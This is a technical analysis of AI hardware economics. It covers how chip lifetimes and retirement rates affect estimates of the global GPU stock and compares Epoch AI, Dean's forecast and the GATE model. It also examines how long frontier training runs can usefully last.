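As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that spending stays at its 2026 level until 2035 and that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP/s each year. Growth of 2.6-fold a year through 2026 would mean sales of about 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 32 million in 2026. The table shows the stock at the end of each year in millions of H100-equivalents. "Replacement" is the share of that year's budget spent replacing retired chips.

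| Year | Added | Stock, 3-year life | Replacement | Stock, 6-year life | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 49 | 6% | 52 | under 1% |
| 2027 | 42 | 86 | 11% | 93 | 1% |
| 2028 | 54 | 128 | 23% | 147 | 1% |
| 2029 | 70 | 166 | 46% | 215 | 3% |
| 2030 | 91 | 216 | 46% | 302 | 5% |
| 2031 | 119 | 281 | 46% | 408 | 10% |
| 2032 | 154 | 365 | 46% | 531 | 21% |
| 2035 | 339 | 801 | 46% | 1,166 | 21% |

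With a three-year life, the chips bought in the large purchases of 2026 retire in 2029. From then on, replacing old chips costs $455 billion a year out of a $1 trillion annual budget. With a six-year life, replacement costs $26 billion in 2029 and levels off at about $207 billion a year in 2032. Replacement never takes the whole budget because newer chips are cheaper per FLOP/s, so matching a three-year-old chip's output costs less than half the chip's original price.

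The stock keeps growing quickly for a while after spending stops growing, because each year's purchases are still large compared with the chips already installed. If chips last three years, the stock grows 75% in 2027 and 49% in 2028 before settling at 30% a year. If they last six years, growth doesn't fall to 30% until 2032. A forecaster who assumes short lifetimes will therefore expect a sharper slowdown. The gap between the two stocks widens from 6% to 46% within five years.

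If hardware also stopped improving in 2026, owners would add 32 million H100-equivalents every year. The stock would stop growing at 96 million in 2028 with a three-year life, or at 192 million in 2031 with a six-year life, and all later spending would go on replacements. But nobody would choose to retire chips after three years, because they would stay worth running for 20 years or more. Owners would mostly keep them until they failed, so the relevant lifetime would be closer to the physical one.

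A collapse in spending would make the lifetime matter even more. If owners bought no chips after 2026, the whole stock would be retired by the end of 2029 with a three-year life, but 95% of it would still be running with a six-year life, because most of the chips would date from 2025 and 2026.

Electricity limits how much owners can gain by keeping chips longer. If spending is flat and performance per watt improves as fast as performance per dollar, each year's purchases need the same amount of power. Keeping chips for six years instead of three then takes twice as much power and provides 46% more computing. An operator with a fixed amount of power would get 37% more computing by replacing chips every three years instead of every six, but would spend twice as much on chips.

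### How estimates of the stock handle retirement

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of sales by the main designers of AI chips, adds up shipments since 2022 for Nvidia and since 2023 or 2024 for most other companies, without subtracting retired chips. According to its documentation, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. The formula supports this, since at 2.6-fold annual growth, chips less than two years old make up 85% of all chips ever sold. If chips lasted only three years, counting all past sales would overstate the stock by 6%.

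Using cumulative sales to estimate the working stock would be much less accurate some years into a slowdown. After a long period of sales growing 1.3-fold a year, cumulative sales would exceed the working stock by 84% if chips lasted three years and by 26% if they lasted six.

An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's data-centre chips up to the end of 2024, does subtract failed chips. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's revenue, used a dataset of known computing clusters to work out which chips customers bought, and assumed that chips fail at an average age of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On these assumptions, the chips' total computing power grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019 and reached 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, equivalent to about four million H100s.

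The five-year average lifetime is a compromise between the roughly three years implied by Titan's failure records and the roughly nine implied by the faults in Meta's Llama 3 run. Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds. Replacing the average with three or nine years left the growth rate at 2.3-fold and gave stocks of about 3 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^21, respectively.

The stock model gives a gap of about a fifth, less than the third that those rounded totals suggest. The gap would be only 9% if every chip lasted exactly three or exactly nine years. It is larger because lifetimes vary, and early failures reduce the stock far more than retirements at the end of a chip's life. When the average lifetime is three years and the standard deviation is 1.5, about one chip in eleven fails within its first year, and in a boom most of the stock is about that young.

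Epoch AI also finds that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of total computing power about four years after its introduction. Retirement has little to do with this. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, the A100 generation's share dropped from 87% to 21% because buyers added far more H100s, even though the generation's combined speed rose from 7.4 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. When the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, a generation that makes up all of it will fall to 43% within a year after buyers switch to something newer. At 1.3-fold growth, falling to half would take more than two and a half years unless owners retired the old chips.

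Retirement plays a similarly small part in a forecast by Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*. It supplies the computing figures for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development. These are its projections, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made that year | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

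According to a footnote, chips stay usable for roughly four years. Production from 2024 to 2027 totals 101 million, close to the projected stock of 100 million. A three-year life would give 96 million, and never retiring any chips would give 105 million, including the two million that Dean assumes existed before 2023. The stock varies by 9% across these retirement assumptions, and the growth assumptions matter more. Epoch AI's count of 20 million at the end of 2025 was slightly ahead of the forecast, and another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring it to 52 million at the end of 2026 instead of the forecast 40 million.

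### Recalculating *GATE* with a lower rate

Retirement has the largest effect in *GATE*, which removes a constant 30% of the stock a year:

change in stock per year = additions − 0.3 × stock

The paper calculates the rate as one divided by Titan's 2.8-year average, which is actually 36% a year. Titan's records suggest a much lower failure rate, probably well under 10% a year.

The main text of *GATE* justifies the high rate by citing obsolescence as well as physical wear. But the model measures its stock in operations per year, which obsolescence doesn't reduce until owners switch their old chips off. *GATE* already represents better hardware by letting each new dollar buy more operations, so shrinking the old stock because newer chips are better would count the same progress twice.

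A more realistic version would combine a failure rate of 4% a year, like that of Titan's replacement GPUs, with retirement of the survivors at 7.5 years, the age that the lifetime model gives for that failure rate. The stock is then

stock = A × (1 − e^(−(n+δ)T)) / (n + δ)

In years' worth of current additions, the results are:

| Growth per year | *GATE*'s rate of 0.3 | 4% failures, retirement at 7.5 years | Ratio |
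|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 1.3-fold | 1.78 | 2.96 | 1.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 6.48 | 1.94 |

Even in a boom, the lower retirement rate makes the stock of chips 26% larger, compared with 6% from doubling a fixed three-year life. The effect is larger because a constant rate retires new chips as readily as old ones. Still, when the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, a 26% increase equals only about three months of growth. At 1.3-fold growth, the lower rate makes the stock 67% larger, which equals nearly two years of growth.

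The effect is larger still if the comparison holds spending fixed instead of additions. *GATE* assumes that buyers pay more per unit of computing when they expand quickly, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. At its default settings, the spending needed is proportional to

stock × ((2x + 1)^4 − 1)

where x is yearly additions divided by the stock. Replacements count as additions, so a high retirement rate raises x and makes every chip more expensive. For the same spending, the lower rate gives a stock 1.9 times as large at 2.6-fold growth, 2.8 times as large at 1.3-fold growth and 2.9 times as large with no growth.

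The penalty on replacements is reasonable in a shortage, when someone replacing a broken chip pays the same high price as everyone else. It makes less sense once the stock has stopped growing, because chipmakers would already have the factories to supply a steady flow of replacements, so the ratio of 2.9 is probably too high. These ratios also hold spending fixed, whereas *GATE* calculates how much to invest at each moment, and that amount would change if chips lasted longer.

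### What a single training run can use

A training run uses only a small part of the stock of GPUs. At 40% utilisation, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. That is more than a hundred times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of. In Dean's forecast, each of the leading company's big training runs uses between 2% and 5% of the world's AI computing.

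Those percentages may be too high, because Dean assumes that OpenAI used 40% of its computing in 2024 for training runs and 33% for serving customers. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing that year went to other uses.

Much of the world's stock of AI chips belongs to companies that don't train the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. A developer's own computing is therefore a better starting point for forecasting training runs than the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced regular estimates of each developer's computing for five leading developers.

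These developers also have younger chips than everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Even if OpenAI had kept every chip it had at the end of 2023, those chips would have made up only 6% of the later total.

The chips used in a training run also need fast connections to each other, so they usually have to be in the same place. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, or 3.5% of the 20 million. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, which is faster than the total stock has grown. Keeping old chips running at other sites does not increase that capacity.

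Adding old chips to a new cluster is difficult even when they are nearby, because the fastest chips in a run usually have to wait for the slowest after every step. Suppose a developer combines 10,000 H100s with 10,000 A100s, which have about a third of the peak speed. If every chip gets the same amount of work, all 20,000 run at the A100's pace and together do as much as about 6,700 H100s, so the developer would be better off using the 10,000 H100s alone.

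Giving each H100 three times as much work as each A100 would bring the total to the equivalent of at most 13,300 H100s. The developer would then have to divide the model unevenly between chips with different amounts of memory, and couldn't use any number format that the A100s lack.

During a boom, there is little reason to combine old machines with new ones for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance of the leading machines has grown 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold. At that rate, the leading machine from three years earlier is about a sixteenth as fast as the current one, so adding it to the current one would increase the available compute by about 6%, even if combining them caused no loss of performance.

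Old chips are more useful to training when they take over other work. Answering users' queries, generating training data and running small experiments all divide into jobs that a few chips can handle. If OpenAI moved its 100,000 H100-equivalents from 2023 to such jobs, it could free as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents of newer chips for training. The number would be lower for work that suits new chips especially well. If newer chips do 1.8 times as much inference per FLOP/s, as Li's figures for AI agents suggest, the old chips would free only about 56,000.

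This substitution could make the lifetime of chips matter more for training than for the total stock. Suppose a developer adds 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, keeps chips for six years, and uses 40% of its computing to serve customers. If it kept chips for only three years, it would lose nearly a third of its computing. If it still had to serve the same customers, the whole loss would fall on training and research, reducing the computing available for them by about half. If additions grew 2.6-fold a year instead, the same change in lifetime would reduce computing for training and research by only 9%.

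## How long to train on one set of chips

A developer that can't get more chips can still do a larger training run by training for longer on the chips it has. The chips would allow very long runs, since the illustrative chip is worth running for 7.3 years and a 90-day run takes up only about 3% of that. But a developer that starts a long run commits itself to the hardware and methods available at the start, and a rival that starts later can use better ones.

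In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a training run can last before it would have been better to start later. The limit ranges from about six months to 3.6 years, depending on what improves in the meantime.

### Starting early or starting late

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and needs a finished model by a fixed date. It spends the whole budget on chips D years before the deadline and runs them until then. Because price-performance grows at rate g, each dollar spent D years early buys only e^(−gD) times as much speed as a dollar spent on the last day. The chips then run for D years, so

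FLOP per dollar by the deadline ∝ D · e^(−gD)

Starting slightly earlier increases the running time at a proportional rate of 1/D and reduces price-performance at a rate of g. The developer gets the most computation when the two are equal:

D = 1/g

When g is 0.28, the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. The faster rates that fit recent chip purchases, 0.34 to 0.40, shorten it to 2.9 to 2.5 years. A run that misses the best length by a year or so loses little computation. At a g of 0.28, a two-year run gets 87% as much computation as a 3.6-year run, and a five-year run gets 94%.

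Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona, all astronomers, had found the same rule in 1999 in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finishing date. Computing power per dollar was then doubling every 18 months, so 1/g was 26 months. A calculation shorter than that would finish earliest if started at once. One that would take 41 months on 1999 machines would finish about three months sooner if the researcher waited a year and then bought a faster computer.

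### Bigger budgets and better algorithms

Hardware isn't the only thing that improves while a developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that spending on training runs was growing at a rate of 1.03 a year, or 2.8-fold. For algorithms they used a 44-fold improvement over seven years, a rate of 0.54. If b is the growth rate of budgets and q is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, each gives the developer another reason to wait, and the best length becomes

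D = 1/(g + b + q)

This formula assumes that the developer buys all its chips at the start. In practice, it could save the half-trained model and continue on a larger cluster as more money came in. These are the best lengths with and without that option:

| What improves over time | All chips bought at the start | Chips added during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years | – |
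| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

Adding chips during training cancels the effect of rising budgets in the third row. A developer that starts early can still spend next year's money on next year's chips, so it gains nothing by waiting for a larger budget.

Sevilla and colleagues added the 10.2-month case in May 2026. It assumes the developer can change hardware during the run but has to keep the algorithm it started with. Rising budgets then matter again, because the developer adds more chips every month and all of them run an outdated algorithm.

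An outdated method can greatly increase the amount of training a program needs, as OpenAI found with OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. The original training run lasted 296 days, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI kept changing the program's design during the run. It then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20% as much training to beat the original in 98% of games, though OpenAI could not have reached that design without the first run.

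The summary of the 2022 report still gives a limit of less than three months for developers who can't change their hardware, which has caused some confusion. That figure came from an error in the growth rate of budgets. Sevilla and colleagues corrected the limit to 6.5 months in the calculation in 2023 but didn't update the summary.

In 2025, Epoch AI updated its estimate for the case in which hardware and algorithms improve over time. It put algorithmic progress at threefold a year, much faster than the earlier estimate, and hardware progress at 1.35-fold. The best length for a training run fell from 1.2 years to 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left out rising budgets because it thinks developers can add chips during a run with some engineering effort. But if developers add chips and have to keep the original algorithm, the May 2026 formula applies.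 It gives about seven months with the 2025 inputs and budgets growing 2.4-fold a year.

The speed of hardware progress has little effect on these newer results, so forecasters who disagree about g can still agree about how long runs should last. Raising hardware progress from the bottom of Epoch AI's range to the top (1.25-fold to 1.47-fold a year) shortens the best run only from 9.1 months to 8.1. Raising algorithmic progress from twofold to sixfold a year shortens it from 12 months to less than six. Even if hardware slowed to a doubling every ten years while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the best run would last only about ten months.

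### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

In 2023, a student working with Epoch AI researchers tested the model on past training runs. The data covered 746 runs, but most entries didn't record the run's length, and only 95 were usable for most of the tests. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. A newer estimate of algorithmic progress had lowered the model's strictest limit to 5.4 months, so the run slightly exceeded that limit but was within all the others.

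The limits held up better than the reasoning behind them. The average run used a GPU released 2.54 years earlier, with about half the price-performance of the best one available, whereas developers who timed their runs to get the most computation per dollar would buy recent chips. Runs of more than 10^20 FLOP used GPUs that were three years old on average. Developers also didn't seem to be trading run length against hardware quality, because longer runs within a given year didn't use worse chips, except in 2016, for which there were only four runs.

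The age of the GPUs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test charged every run the full purchase price of its chips, which is a sunk cost for a developer that already owns a cluster. Some developers still train on much older chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose main training took about 23 days on up to 512 A100s, nearly six years after that chip came out.

A stronger reason to doubt the model is that new chips arrive every year or two, while most runs last weeks or a few months. A developer who delays a three-month run by a month will usually get the same chip. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the student that they didn't plan around future hardware or algorithms because both improve in jumps that are hard to predict. The student was more than 95% confident that the model doesn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths,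 but still considered its upper limits plausible.

Sevilla, Epoch AI's chief executive, later replied that the argument still gives a convincing upper limit. He agreed that developers consider other things. As he understands it, they mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. He expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, at least while hardware and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have.

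The 2022 report argued that developers don't need to plan this way for the limit to work, because many laboratories start runs at different times and the largest model in any quarter will come from whichever one happened to choose close to the best length. This argument assumes that all laboratories have the same budget. With the 2025 inputs, a three-month run achieves 67% as much as an 8.6-month run after allowing for better algorithms, so a laboratory could make up the difference by spending 50% more. Budgets differ by far more than that. Competition probably rules out runs of several years, but it doesn't push developers from three months to nine.

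### Chips are still valuable after the run

The model also assigns the whole price of the chips to one training run, as if they were worthless afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the model doesn't apply to developers who rent a small part of the available chips, a case they hadn't studied in depth. But it doesn't fit owners well either, because they can sell their chips or use them for something else after the run. Amortised cost therefore includes only part of the chips' price.

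If chips lose value at rate g, a developer who sells one after D years loses P × (1 − e^(−gD)). With a fixed amount to lose, it can afford more chips the sooner it sells them. Dividing the earlier expression by this loss gives

FLOP per dollar ∝ D · e^(−gD) / (1 − e^(−gD)) = D / (e^(gD) − 1)

This falls steadily as D increases, so there is no best length, and a shorter run is always better. The next table compares the two assumptions with g at 0.28. It also gives the number of illustrative chips that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need:

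| Run length | FLOP per dollar if chips are worthless afterwards | FLOP per dollar if the developer resells them | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 99% | 950,000 |
| 3 months | 18% | 97% | 320,000 |
| 9 months | 46% | 90% | 110,000 |
| 1 year | 58% | 87% | 79,000 |
| 3.6 years | 100% | 58% | 22,000 |

The percentages in the second column are relative to the best run, which lasts 3.6 years, and those in the third column are relative to an extremely short run.

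Counting the resale value of the chips reverses the ranking, so shorter runs get more computation per dollar. But a nine-month run gets only 7% less per dollar than a three-month run, so on hardware costs alone, a developer short of chips would lose little by training for nine months.

Algorithmic progress is a much stronger reason to keep runs short. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer who starts nine months before the deadline has to use worse ones than a developer who starts three months before it. With the 2025 inputs, the nine-month run achieves only about half as much per dollar as the three-month run.

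The original assumption suits a developer that can't raise more money up front. If it has $1.28 billion, it can buy 32,000 of the illustrative chips, and being able to sell them later doesn't help it buy more today. But a developer can often get a larger cluster by borrowing against the chips or renting them from a cloud company. The largest developers also have plenty of other work for the chips once the run ends.

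### How many chips a run can use at once

Even if shorter training is always better, developers can't train a model in an afternoon on millions of chips, partly because they can divide the work only so far. The chips process the training data in batches and have to adjust the model after each batch before starting the next. Within a batch, they have to calculate the model's layers in order. When a developer adds chips, each one gets a smaller piece of the calculation and spends more of its time exchanging results. Larger batches would help, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns.

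Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that, for a three-month run on H100-era technology, utilisation begins to fall significantly above about 10^28 FLOP and a run of more than about 10^31 FLOP is impossible. The best available links between machines could raise the first limit to about 10^30 FLOP. Shorter runs would reach both limits at smaller sizes because they would have time for fewer batches.

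A three-month run of 10^28 FLOP would be about 20 times as large as Grok 4's and would need 3.2 million of the illustrative chips. Few developers could get that many, so the supply of chips is usually the tighter limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the slowdown in the growth of training runs, argues that AI companies ran out of GPUs. It cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of the year. A three-month run of 10^27 FLOP would have used nearly two-thirds of them if they were all like the illustrative chip, but less than a fifth of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had by the end of 2025.

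Large data centres have since made short runs easier. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs as large as GPT-4's each month, or about 70 in the time GPT-4's own run took. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take the whole site about two months.

Sevilla and colleagues list hardware failures as a reason to keep runs short, but they can also be a reason to train for longer on fewer chips. The number of faults depends on total chip-hours, so using three times as many chips for a third of the time doesn't change the number of faults, but each one stops three times as many chips. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 110,000 chips would stop about every 28 minutes, and one on 320,000 chips about every 10 minutes. Developers using clusters that large need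 more reliable hardware, or ways to recover from a fault without stopping every chip.

### What to assume about run length in a forecast

Frontier language models took longer and longer to train in the early 2020s. Epoch AI estimates that their training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit of about nine months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. But the largest runs in Epoch AI's list of training times stopped getting longer in 2023:

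| Model | Published | Training time | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10^26 |

xAI trained Grok 3 with 17 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4, in slightly less time. If run lengths had kept growing 1.4-fold a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about six months. A few large runs may have lasted longer than either model's, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days to train.

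Some of the longest recent runs on the list were for much smaller models. The Technology Innovation Institute spent 180 days training Falcon-180B and LG spent 133 days on EXAONE 4.0, though each model used less than a fifth as much computation as GPT-4. This is consistent with developers lengthening their runs mainly because they lack chips.

For a forecast that multiplies chips by run length, three months is therefore a better starting point than a rising trend, with nine months to a year as the upper end. If a forecaster starts from a 90-day run in 2025 and extends the 1.4-fold annual trend, runs would last 16 months by 2030 and seven years by 2035. If runs stay at 90 days instead, the forecast for 2030 would be 5.4 times too high. The computation used to train frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, so that error equals about one year's growth.

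That growth rate includes the effect of longer runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates how much computation each model would have used if its developer had trained it on the same hardware for exactly a year. That amount grew only 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation to longer runs, although the two growth rates imply about a quarter. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the trend, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models at any time and 48% among the five largest.

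If run lengths stayed fixed, developers would have to expand their training clusters 4.8-fold a year to keep up the old rate. The world's computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so a single run's share of it would have to nearly double every year. Developers can do that for a while, because the largest runs still use only a small part of the total.

A forecast also needs a third factor, the share of the developer's chips that work on the run, because a developer may not use all its chips for one run. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although it had more chips by then, and Epoch AI notes that the supply of computing has grown relative to the size of training runs. Lengthening a run from three months to nine triples its computation but leaves time for only a third as many such runs on the same chips.
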